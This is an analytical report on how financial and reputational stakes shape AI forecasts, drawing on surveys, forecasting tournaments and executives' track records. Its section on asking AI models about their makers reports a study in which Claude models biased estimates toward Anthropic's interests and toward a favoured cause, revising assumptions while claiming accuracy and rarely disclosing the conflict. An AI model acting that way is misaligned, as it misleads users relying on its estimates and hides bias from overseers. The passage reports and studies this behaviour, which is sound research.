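Now suppose the forecaster wants to protect a reputation before an audience that expects honesty. The audience knows that honest forecasters report the midpoint between 2040 and the date their private evidence points to, so it would infer from a forecast of 2035 that the evidence pointed to 2030. But the forecaster's best guess is that AGI will arrive around 2035, which would make that evidence look five years off. To seem to have had evidence pointing to 2035, the forecaster instead publishes 2037.5, the midpoint between 2035 and 2040.

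An audience that knows about this trick will correct for it. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasters then become vague, in the simplest case saying only "earlier than most people think" or "later". The audience cannot tell a forecaster whose evidence points to 2039 from one whose evidence points to 2015, because both use the same word.

A contest pushes forecasters the other way. When only the closest forecast wins, a forecaster benefits from being right when few others are. Moving slightly from 2035 towards 2030 takes the forecaster away from the crowd around 2040 and hardly lowers the chance of being right, because the forecaster's own probability curve peaks at 2035 and is nearly flat there. If all the rivals report honestly, the best entry in this example is 2030 itself. If the rivals exaggerate too, their forecasts are already more spread out, so exaggerating gains the forecaster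 less. Everyone then settles on a weight of about 0.618, and the forecaster publishes a date close to 2034.

The size of these distortions depends on how firmly people hold the common view. In the table, *r* is the reliability of the private evidence divided by the reliability of the common view. Reliability is one divided by the variance of the error.

| Aim | Weight on private evidence | Date if *r* = 1 | Date if *r* = 9 |
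|---|---|---|---|
| Honest best estimate | *r* / (1 + *r*) | 2035 | 2031 |
| Reputation, with a trusting audience | (*r* / (1 + *r*))² | 2037.5 | 2031.9 |
| Winning a contest | (√(*r*² + 4*r*) − *r*) / 2 | 2033.8 | 2030.9 |

When the common view is little more than a guess, as it arguably is for AGI, the three dates nearly coincide. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory experiment by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, supports this prediction. Participants acting as forecasters told the truth more often when the outcome was more uncertain. The experiment also found two patterns of behaviour that the standard theory did not predict.

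The reputation model assumes that forecasters know no more about their own skill than the audience does. Forecasters who do know they are good have a reason to exaggerate, because better information justifies moving further from the common view. Neither model implies that commentators will predict early dates. If most forecasters expect AGI by 2030, a contestant with evidence for a later date gains by overstating how late it will be.

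Data on economic forecasters fit the contest model fairly well. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum) covers 1,197 predictions of American economic growth that 129 firms published between 1976 and 1995. Industrial corporations, which mainly use forecasts for their own planning, differed from the average forecast by 0.37 percentage points. Independent forecasters, who need publicity to find clients, differed by 0.82 points. The press encouraged forecasts far from the average by celebrating each year's winner and not naming the worst performers, who might otherwise have stopped taking part.

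The firms' interests made the forecasts more scattered but did not noticeably bias them in one direction. Laster and colleagues found little sign that an industry's forecasters were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic, and the average forecast was more accurate than those of all but one of the 38 firms with long records. But their industry categories did not distinguish firms that gain from fast growth. Averaging also cannot remove a bias that most forecasters share, which is a danger if nearly everyone who forecasts AI gains when it seems important.

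A contest for accuracy also needs a result. Forecasts of next year's growth can be judged within months, but a prediction of AGI in 2040 may not be settled for fourteen years, and even then people may disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Laster and colleagues also mention the "Rolodex hypothesis", that extreme forecasters gain publicity whether or not they are right, because journalists know to call them when they want a reliable optimist or pessimist. This seems to describe much AI commentary better than either formal model does.

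### Media attention and accuracy

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent twenty years collecting predictions from hundreds of experts on politics and economics. In *The problem with punditry*, he reports that experts who specialised in optimistic ten-year forecasts gave an average probability of 65% to outcomes that happened 15% of the time. Those who specialised in pessimistic forecasts gave 70% to outcomes that happened 12% of the time. Neither group suffered much for its errors.

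Tetlock borrows Isaiah Berlin's distinction between "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who combine several and qualify what they say. Foxes made fewer mistakes, but hedgehogs received more media attention. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock found that experts who framed arguments in "on the one hand, on the other" terms were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less prominent (0.28). The second correlation implies that style accounted for only about 8% of the variation in prominence. Tetlock thinks that the media and overconfident experts seek each other out.

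Famous successes are a poor guide to who forecasts well. Tetlock told WNYC Studios that hedgehogs made a disproportionate share of the most far-sighted predictions of the last fifty years, even though their overall record was worse. This is consistent with the contest model, in which people who make extreme forecasts are usually wrong but share the credit with few others when they are right. A commentator who correctly predicted one leap in AI may therefore deserve less trust about the next one than the success suggests. However, these findings concern politics and markets and do not show that any particular bold forecast about AI is wrong.

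### Interested parties who question other people's motives

In February 2026 Fortune published *The billion-dollar justification*, in which Stout (2026) attacked AI companies for warning about job losses. Stout argued that companies which have raised billions must promise to transform the whole economy, because nobody would pay so much for a tool that makes people 20% faster. Stout ended by telling readers to ask "who benefits from you believing that?" when they hear such warnings.

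The same question applies to Stout, founder and chief executive of webAI, whose AI runs on customers' own devices. His commentary recommends putting AI in the hands of individuals and organisations instead of "concentrating it in distant systems", a contrast that fairly describes his product and his competitors'. He also offers evidence unrelated to his job: AI appeared in only 4.5% of layoff plans in 2025, and the companies predicting the end of software engineering were still hiring thousands of engineers. Anyone can check these facts, but they describe 2025 and are a limited guide to how better systems will affect employment.

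In *The death of humanity*, Messer (2026) makes a similar accusation against people who warn of catastrophe, writing that most of them "need it to be dangerous, because being dangerous makes them important". Messer co-founded Collective[i], which sells AI to businesses, and he predicts "the most magical" era in human history. He cites job growth reported by PwC, a consultancy that sells AI advice. He also claims that the warnings shifted from jobs to extinction in late 2023, when the predicted unemployment failed to appear. But Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, which is just as sceptical of the warnings of extinction, traces them at least to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

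Ball argues that we should answer predictions of extinction by examining how they are framed and who persuaded the public to defer to AI developers as experts, rather than by disputing the probabilities. This is a reasonable criticism of news coverage, which often assumes that people who can build a system can also foresee its effects. But the probabilities still need to be debated, because a risk may be real even if the industry has framed it to suit itself.

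Critics question forecasting that philanthropists pay for. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that has received grants from Coefficient Giving, studies the consequences of AI and so gains if people expect them to be large. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the institute's survey of 560 people about AI's effects on the American economy: 401 members of the public, 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy research, and 38 forecasters with very accurate records. The median respondent expected annual growth of only 2.5%, although a more dramatic result might have suited the team, which includes Tetlock, better.

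A funder can still influence a survey through its questions. This survey also asked what would happen if AI progressed rapidly, and readers who want a dramatic number can quote those answers without the condition. A critic writing at thinkingaides asked why researchers with access to policymakers were spending money to collect beliefs about the future instead of policy ideas, and called some of the questions "expensive noise". This objection is to the survey's usefulness, and it would be equally strong if a neutral body had paid.

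### How much a motive should lower trust

A person's statement is evidence for a claim to the extent that the person would be more likely to make it if it were true than if it were false. In odds form,

new odds = old odds × (*a* / *b*),

where *a* is the chance that the speaker would make the claim if it were true, and *b* the chance if it were false.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will arrive within ten years. A commentator with nothing to gain might predict this 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, so hearing the prediction should raise the listener's estimate to 80%. A commentator whose audience likes bold forecasts might predict it 90% of the time when it is true and 60% when it is false, which should raise the estimate only to 60%. If a commentator would predict it regardless, the estimate should stay at 50%. A motive can therefore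 make a prediction useless as evidence, but the prediction counts against AGI arriving within ten years only if commentators make it more often when it is false than when it is true.

Motives matter most when the audience has to take the speaker's word. For example, a claim about what someone saw inside a laboratory depends almost entirely on that person's honesty and judgement. The strength of an argument from published data depends on the data, whoever makes it, although a speaker with a stake in the conclusion may have left out data that weaken it. Distrust is also more reasonable when the speaker will face no consequences for being wrong, which is true of most long-range forecasts.

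Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight, but they can be hard to identify. Messer emphasizes a March 2026 paper in which Anthropic's own economists found no detectable rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI. If Anthropic profits from seeming able to replace workers, this finding goes against its interest. But the company also has reason to reassure the public and legislators about jobs, and the finding helps it do that.

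Jacob Coxon made a clearer sacrifice when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He warned in a post that the leading companies were gambling with people's lives, and more than a hundred million people read it within a day. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) describes the announcement as part of a media strategy by a movement to which Coxon already belonged. Goertzel, who leads his own AGI project, nevertheless calls Coxon's fear heartfelt and notes that he left two months before his shares in the company vested. Giving up that money is good evidence that Coxon is sincere, even if the publicity was some compensation. It is much weaker evidence that he is right, since he apparently held the same fears before he worked at any of these companies.

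Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, compares groups of experts, which is more promising than examining one speaker at a time. If company profits explained the warnings, experts without ties to the companies should worry less, but Alexander argues from a survey of AI researchers that they worry about as much. He has his own audience to keep, as the writer of a popular newsletter and co-author of *AI 2027*, but readers can check the survey without trusting him. If he is right, the warnings can be explained without profit, although academics who study AI also gain when the subject seems very important.

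## Do people with a stake in AI forecast differently?

Motivated forecasting is a shift in a person's forecasts, conscious or not, towards whatever benefits them. If it affects predictions about AI, people who would gain from an early AGI should predict earlier dates than equally well-informed people who would not. A person's predictions should also change when their stake does, for example when they join an AI company or sell its shares. Surveys comparing industry staff with other experts have found small differences. They have not yet shown how a person's forecasts change when that person changes jobs, which would be better evidence.

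### Stock analysts and a mock lawsuit

The effect of interests on forecasts is easier to measure outside AI. When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank leads the sale for a fee, and the bank's analysts may later advise investors on whether to buy. In *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999), Roni Michaely and Kent Womack studied American companies that listed in 1990 and 1991. In the first month the rules allowed such advice, analysts at the lead bank issued 50% more "buy" recommendations than analysts at other firms. The shares they recommended later performed worse than those recommended by other firms' analysts. Investors partly discounted the lead bank's advice, as prices rose by 2.7% after its recommendations and by 4.4% after those from other firms.

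Some of this could be honest error. A company may hire the bank whose analysts think most highly of it, and those analysts would then be too optimistic even if the fee didn't influence them.

Random assignment removes this problem. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the papers from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident in which the plaintiff wanted $100,000. One student played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Both guessed what a judge had awarded and earned a small bonus for coming close. Plaintiffs guessed about $18,600 more than defendants when students learned their roles before reading the papers, but only about $6,900 more when they learned them afterward. Having a stake seems to have biased the guesses largely by changing how students read the evidence, an effect they could not easily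 have noticed or corrected. A researcher who learns about AI while working for a developer resembles the students who knew their roles from the start.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), known as LEAP, is the largest comparison of expert groups on AI. Every month it collects forecasts from 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. It also surveys about 60 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 1,400 members of the public. The first three rounds, in 2025, covered subjects such as mathematics, drug discovery, self-driving cars and AI's electricity use.

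The organisers compared every pair of expert groups on each question where one answer clearly implied faster AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. At the 5% threshold they used, chance alone would produce about 20. They concluded that the four groups largely expect the same future, and that the data do not support the popular belief that AI companies' employees are more optimistic than economists.

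The result rules out a large gap between industry staff and the other groups. The four groups make six pairs, three of which include industry staff, so about 204 of the comparisons involve them. If industry staff had differed from everyone else by half a standard deviation on every question, well over a hundred of those comparisons should have been significant. A gap of a tenth of a standard deviation would have produced about 30 significant differences across all the comparisons, close to the 32 that LEAP found. Chance could also have produced 32, because the same people answered all the questions and their answers are correlated.

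LEAP reveals much less about the companies that make the boldest claims. Only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. According to Karger and colleagues, another 21 worked for other prominent developers or heavily funded AI companies, or had contributed to leading models. If those at the five companies forecast half a standard deviation more progress than everyone else, and the other industry respondents forecast the same as people outside the industry, the industry average would rise by only 0.13 of a standard deviation. Most of LEAP's comparisons could not detect a difference that small.

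The industry group also mixes people with opposing interests, since frontier developers and the firms that build products on their models gain from different forecasts. If staff at both skewed their forecasts towards their own interests, their errors could cancel out in the average.

Later rounds have not settled whether people with a stake in AI forecast differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the fourth round, from late 2025, which asked about claims that AI companies particularly want investors to believe. The median expert predicted 92 gigawatts of very large data centres worldwide by the end of 2030, and the median superforecaster predicted 86, which was not a statistically significant difference. But the summary compares experts with superforecasters and the public, and does not separate experts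 by employer.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, in a later round, 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to be good for the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public. Most superforecasters have less to gain from AI than the experts do, so a stake in AI does not explain which group is most hopeful. But being hopeful about AI is different from expecting AGI soon, and many safety researchers who expect AGI soon also fear it.

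### The Chicago Fed survey

The survey by Karger and colleagues, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published as a working paper in March 2026, asked for more detail. Between October 2025 and February 2026, its 560 respondents completed a questionnaire that took about eight hours. The 52 AI specialists among them were 27 industry professionals and 25 policy professionals. All the groups gave probabilities for three descriptions of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people:

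- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do nearly all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and compresses years of research into months or days.

They also forecast American economic growth, both overall and assuming each scenario came true. The table gives average probabilities for the three scenarios and median forecasts of annual growth over the five years ending in 2030 or 2050. Like most of the paper's analyses, it groups industry and policy staff together as "AI experts".

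| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Growth, 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

AI experts gave rapid progress a higher probability than economists did, as we would expect if having a stake in AI raised their forecasts, but only by about two percentage points. A quarter of the AI experts gave it 5% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. The public, which has no special stake, gave it the highest probability of any group.

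Combining industry and policy staff could hide a larger difference. If the policy staff agreed exactly with the economists, the industry staff must have averaged about 18%, almost the same as the public, to produce the combined figure. If the policy staff were more sceptical than the economists, the industry average must have been higher still.

The groups disagreed more about what rapid progress would do to the economy by 2050. In that case, AI experts expected growth of 5.3% a year, against 3.5% for economists. The higher forecast would suit a company that wants investors to expect enormous markets. But the AI experts also expected more harm, with unemployment at 8%, against 6% for economists, and labour's share of national income at 40%, against 45%. The forecasts of harm would not help someone make AI look attractive, though they might help make it look powerful.

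LEAP asked its own panel about the same scenarios in February 2026, and the results do not follow employers' interests closely either. The median AI expert, again from industry or policy, gave rapid progress a 23% chance, compared with 20% for economists and 15% for computer scientists. Yet computer scientists, just over half of whom were professors, predicted the highest growth by 2030 if progress was rapid, at 5.0% a year, compared with 4.0% for AI experts and 3.0% for economists. Training and profession may matter more here than who pays the forecaster.

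Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts for the Chicago Fed survey, and 147 finished it. About 2,200 invitations to industry staff, some of them duplicates, produced 30 completed questionnaires. The paper corrects for differences between the economists who were invited and those who took part, but makes no such correction for industry staff. Staff willing to spend a working day on a questionnaire for $100 an hour may be more careful, or less committed to their company's public message, than colleagues who ignored the invitation. The survey also showed respondents historical data on growth and employment, which the paper suggests may have kept everyone's forecasts close to past trends.

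### Why chief executives differ from staff

The leaders of AI companies predict much more dramatic change than these panels do. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could raise American unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The median economist in the Chicago Fed survey predicted 5% for 2030, and 6% if progress was rapid. In August 2025 Musk endorsed a prediction that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030, while LEAP's median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2%. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, was less extreme and said AGI was five to ten years away.

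Part of the gap comes from comparing different kinds of statement. Amodei described what AI could do rather than what he thought most likely, so a survey respondent who gave 20% unemployment a one-in-ten chance would not contradict him. Executives use their own definitions of AGI, whereas the surveys specify tasks that AI must do as cheaply as people. Reporters are also more likely to quote an executive who predicts upheaval than one who predicts 2.5% growth.

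The simplest remaining explanation is an executive's public role. A chief executive's forecast reaches investors, recruits and legislators under the company's name, while an employee's survey answer is combined with others into a median. Executives might therefore say things in public that they would not write in an anonymous questionnaire. Asking them LEAP's questions privately would test this.

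Executives also have far more money at stake than most of their staff, and they have built their reputations on the forecast. If financial stakes shift beliefs, people with larger shareholdings should make bolder forecasts, whether they are employees or executives. The published results of LEAP and the Chicago Fed survey don't break down forecasts by the size of respondents' shareholdings.

Executives might also forecast faster progress because they have better information. They see models before the public does, and a forecast based on an unreleased model deserves attention even from people who distrust the executive making it. But the researchers who train and test those models see the results at least as early. Inside information might explain why a whole company expects faster progress than outsiders do, but it doesn't explain well why its chief executive makes bolder forecasts than its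 researchers. It should also matter most for forecasts of the next year or two. In the Chicago Fed survey, however, AI experts and economists gave the same median forecast for growth by 2030 and differed by half a percentage point for 2050, and an unreleased model can't reveal much about growth that far ahead.

Finally, the people who founded AI companies were unusually convinced that advanced AI was coming before they founded them. Shane Legg was predicting roughly human-level AI for the 2020s on his blog in 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind. His later wealth cannot have caused that forecast, though it may have made it harder for him to give up.

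### Selection or incentive

A large gap between the forecasts of people at AI companies and those of everyone else would not prove that money had biased anyone, because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to found or join an AI company. Suppose that 300 out of 1,000 researchers expect AGI by 2035, and that 20% of them join AI companies, compared with 5% of the other 700. The companies then employ 95 researchers, of whom 60, or 63%, expect AGI by 2035. Among the 905 researchers who stay outside, 27% do, although nobody has changed their mind. This is a selection effect, a difference caused by who joins a group rather than by what membership does to them.

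Even if a survey found no gap between the forecasts of AI developers' staff and those of outsiders, incentives could still be having an effect. Working at a developer might raise people's forecasts because they own shares and lower them because they see experiments fail every week, and the two effects could cancel out. Disillusioned employees may also leave, which would make the remaining staff look more confident even if no individual had become more confident.

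To separate selection from what happens after joining, researchers would need forecasts from the same people before and after they change jobs. They could compare them with similar people who received an offer and declined it, or who narrowly missed one:

effect of joining = change among joiners − change among similar people who did not join.

Suppose future joiners at first expect AGI in 2038 on average, and the comparison group expects it in 2039. That one-year difference is selection. Two years later, the joiners expect AGI in 2033 and the comparison group expects it in 2036. The comparison group's date is now three years earlier, presumably because of public news. The joiners' date is five years earlier, so joining accounts for the remaining two.

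Those two years could still reflect inside information rather than financial interest. Employees on the same team see much the same results, but those who joined before a large rise in the company's valuation may own shares worth many times more than those of colleagues hired a few months later. If the earlier hires' forecasts moved further than their colleagues' as the valuation rose, inside information would be an unlikely cause. The comparison has to use changes in forecasts because the earlier hires may have believed more strongly in AI from the start.

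A still cleaner test would be a randomised experiment that gives some forecasters shares in AI companies and others cash of equal value, then asks both groups the same questions, much as Babcock and colleagues assigned students to be plaintiffs or defendants. The sums would be tiny compared with a founder's fortune, so finding no difference between the groups would be weak evidence about founders. LEAP could attempt the study of job changes, since it questions the same panel for three years, but too few of its 339 experts may move into or out of leading companies.

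### Asking AI models about their own makers

Researchers can put the same question to an AI model thousands of times and change only the company named in it, which is impossible with a human forecaster. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) did this in *Value Leakage* with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They looked for a bias they call value leakage, in which a model's own preferences affect an answer against the user's wishes. They infer these preferences from patterns in the answers and do not assume that a model pursues them everywhere.

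One question asked for the probability that the AI bubble would burst within five years. The user mentioned a possible investment in one of six companies, which would only make sense if the bubble lasted. Another question quoted a post in which Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of large language models, tagged one of the companies. It then asked how likely it was that any company would reach AGI with such models by 2035. The team worded each question three ways and collected 1,000 answers for every combination of model, wording and company.

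The table shows how much each model's average probability changed, in percentage points, when the question named that model's maker instead of one of the other five companies. A negative number in the first column, or a positive one in the second, favours the maker.

| Model | AI bubble bursts | AGI through language models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −2.3 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | −6.5 | +3.2 |
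| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | −3.2 | +2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | +1.2 | −3.9 |

Claude's answers favoured Anthropic, the GPT models' answers did not consistently favour OpenAI, and Gemini's answers went slightly against Google. An effect of 6.5 percentage points is large enough to matter to an investor, because a four-point difference decided whether the imaginary fund discussed earlier should buy.

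The results on the bubble question have an innocent explanation, because a model might think the user was asking whether a particular company would survive. That explanation doesn't fit the AGI question, which explicitly covered any company and mentioned the tagged one only in passing. Claude's bias was smaller on the AGI question, and Gemini's was larger. Some effects depended heavily on the wording, with Gemini's coming mostly from the casual version and Opus 4.6's almost entirely from the plain one.

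The models rarely disclosed the bias. On the bubble question, Claude's written reasoning often mentioned a conflict of interest but left open whether it had affected the estimate. On the AGI question, the reasoning usually mentioned no conflict. The difference appears only in averages over many answers, so a user who saw only one answer could not have detected it.

The results do not rank the companies fairly. Betley and colleagues tried out most of their tests on Claude first, so the tests may be better at finding Claude's biases than those of other models. A model with no preference for its maker would also score well, even if it were no better at setting preferences aside. Gemini did not favour Google, although it should have if a company's commercial interests simply passed into its models.

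Another of their experiments shows how a model can arrive at a biased estimate while claiming in its reasoning to be honest. The team asked models to estimate quantities that are hard to check, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that a good cause would receive money if the answer fell on one side of a threshold, and a bad cause if it fell on the other. The threshold was the model's own median answer without the bet, so an unbiased model's answers should have fallen on each side half the time. Claude Opus 4.8's answers fell on the side that benefited the good cause about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6's did so about 58% of the time.

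Claude models often revised one assumption after another until the total crossed the threshold, while repeating that the answer was accurate. Most models also reasoned for longer when their first estimate fell on the wrong side of it. Someone who rechecks only unwelcome results will drift towards welcome ones even if each check is reasonable, and this could happen to a human forecaster as easily as to a model.

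Bias can also enter through the choice of evidence. In another test, a user with an interesting job asked for research to help decide whether to take a less interesting one elsewhere. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a well-known paper on how employees can reshape dull jobs, compared with only 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. The model also described the paper as more favourable to moving when Anthropic had made the offer.

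## How accurate interested and disinterested forecasts have been

A biased forecast can be more accurate than an unbiased one. If people with nothing to gain expect an AI capability in 2040, a developer predicts 2030 out of self-interest, and the capability arrives in 2028, the developer is much closer. Finding out who has been right requires comparing dated forecasts with events, and as of December 2026 enough of the forecast dates have passed to begin.

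Specialists have underestimated how capable AI systems would become, but by less than forecasters with no stake in AI. The best-known executives have usually predicted advances too early. There is less evidence on the accuracy of forecasts about AI's economic effects, and almost none on whether people could have stopped or slowed AI's development.

### Ten claims by four executives

The table lists well-known claims by Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Musk made his in a post on X, and Altman in two essays, *Reflections* and *The Gentle Singularity*. Hassabis made his claim about mathematics in a newspaper interview that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) cites, and forecast AGI at a press briefing. Amodei made his in a statement on the Paris AI summit, at the Council on Foreign Relations and in an interview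 with Axios. The last column records whether the event happened in time, regardless of hedges such as "may".

| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, December 2024 | "Increasingly likely" that AI "will superset the intelligence of any single human" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, December 2024 | "~100%" probability that AI "exceeds the intelligence of all humans combined" | 2030 | Not yet due |
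| Altman, January 2025 | "We may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | End of 2025 | Too vague to score |
| Altman, June 2025 | 2026 will "likely" bring "systems that can figure out novel insights" | End of 2026 | Met |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | "Close to solving" a famous mathematical problem, within "a year or year and a half" | July 2026 | Missed |
| Hassabis, March 2025 | AI will start moving towards AGI "over the next five to 10 years" | 2030 to 2035 | Not yet due |
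| Amodei, February 2025 | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter", "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and "almost certainly no later than 2030" | End of 2027, then 2030 | Not yet due |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "writing 90% of the code" in "three to six months" | September 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "writing essentially all of the code" in 12 months | March 2026 | Missed |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years (Axios' paraphrase) | May 2030 | Not yet due |

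Musk's forecast is the most clearly wrong. "Superset" implies that AI would be able to do everything any person can, and almost a year after his deadline it still could not. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task drawn from Epoch's work.

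Whether Amodei's forecasts about code were accurate depends on whose code he meant. In October 2025 he said that the 90% figure had already been reached inside Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. Most listeners would have taken him to mean code written by programmers in general, and on that reading he was wrong on both dates. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so he was right about the direction of the change, but he expected it to happen faster than it did.

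We can already score five of the ten claims. One came true on time, and the other four gave dates that were too early. We would expect this pattern if executives gain from short timelines, but sincere enthusiasm would produce it too. The ten claims are also not a fair sample, because journalists repeat the most dramatic ones.

Hedging protects forecasters from being proved wrong. Amodei said that AI systems more capable than Nobel laureates in most fields would arrive "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and "almost certainly no later than 2030". No outcome could contradict the first part of that forecast, so only the second part puts his reputation at risk.

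### The 2022 tournament

Superforecasters have little to gain from AI, and in the largest test so far they underestimated its progress more than specialists did. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered questions about threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be resolved. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that later occurred.

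| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A common measure of error is the Brier score,

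(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability given, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores zero, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If we treat the four results as yes-or-no questions, the experts' probabilities score about 0.58 on average and the superforecasters' about 0.82. Both groups would have done much better by answering 50% every time.

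The tournament also asked about climate technology, where the specialists again expected faster progress than the superforecasters, but this time were further from the truth. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against predictions of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Specialists seem to expect their own field to advance quickly, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for hydrogen and carbon capture. Their accuracy on AI therefore doesn't show that a career in AI improves a person's judgement.

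The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Neither beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the existing trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100, so we cannot use the results to decide whether to trust the people who warn of extinction or the people who dismiss them.

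### Forecasts for 2025

A later survey had better results. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to predict where several measures would stand at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI helped review the answers.

| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
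| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to 71.7% around the time of the survey, which made those two benchmarks somewhat easier to forecast.

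Most of the respondents had worked on AI or studied it. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Even so, they underestimated hacking, computer use and, above all, revenue, though they overestimated public concern and, slightly, progress on software repairs.

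They had started from an outdated revenue figure, since the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even from that total, the two- or threefold growth many of them expected would have produced at most $19.2 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold. The earlier comparison of Anthropic's sales with its projections showed that a company with an incentive to promise investors fast growth can also underestimate it.

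Reasoning from motives made some forecasts worse. Many respondents predicted lower scores on hacking tests because they thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores that would attract scrutiny. Some made the same argument about OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models are. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and it did. Most of that error came from underestimating how much models could help non-experts, but the assumption about motives would also have lowered the forecasts.

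People who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later were about equally accurate at forecasting benchmark scores. The two groups can agree on next year's scores and still disagree about what high scores mean. Ege Erdil, one of the Mechanize founders who wrote that the future of AI is already settled, has argued publicly that AGI is decades away. He thinks AGI is inevitable but not imminent, and a record of accurate benchmark forecasts would not settle either claim.

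### Two Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven problems. Mathematicians had solved one by the late summer of 2025, when LEAP asked its experts how likely AI was to solve or substantially help to solve another. The median expert put the chance at 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, and at 60% by 2040, according to Murphy and colleagues. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Superforecasters and the public gave much the same answers.

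AI solved one of the problems about a year later. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about ninety years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, gives a proof that it can. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 AI agents, which found a "singularity", a point at which the equations break down. A computer checked the proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that software can verify line by line.

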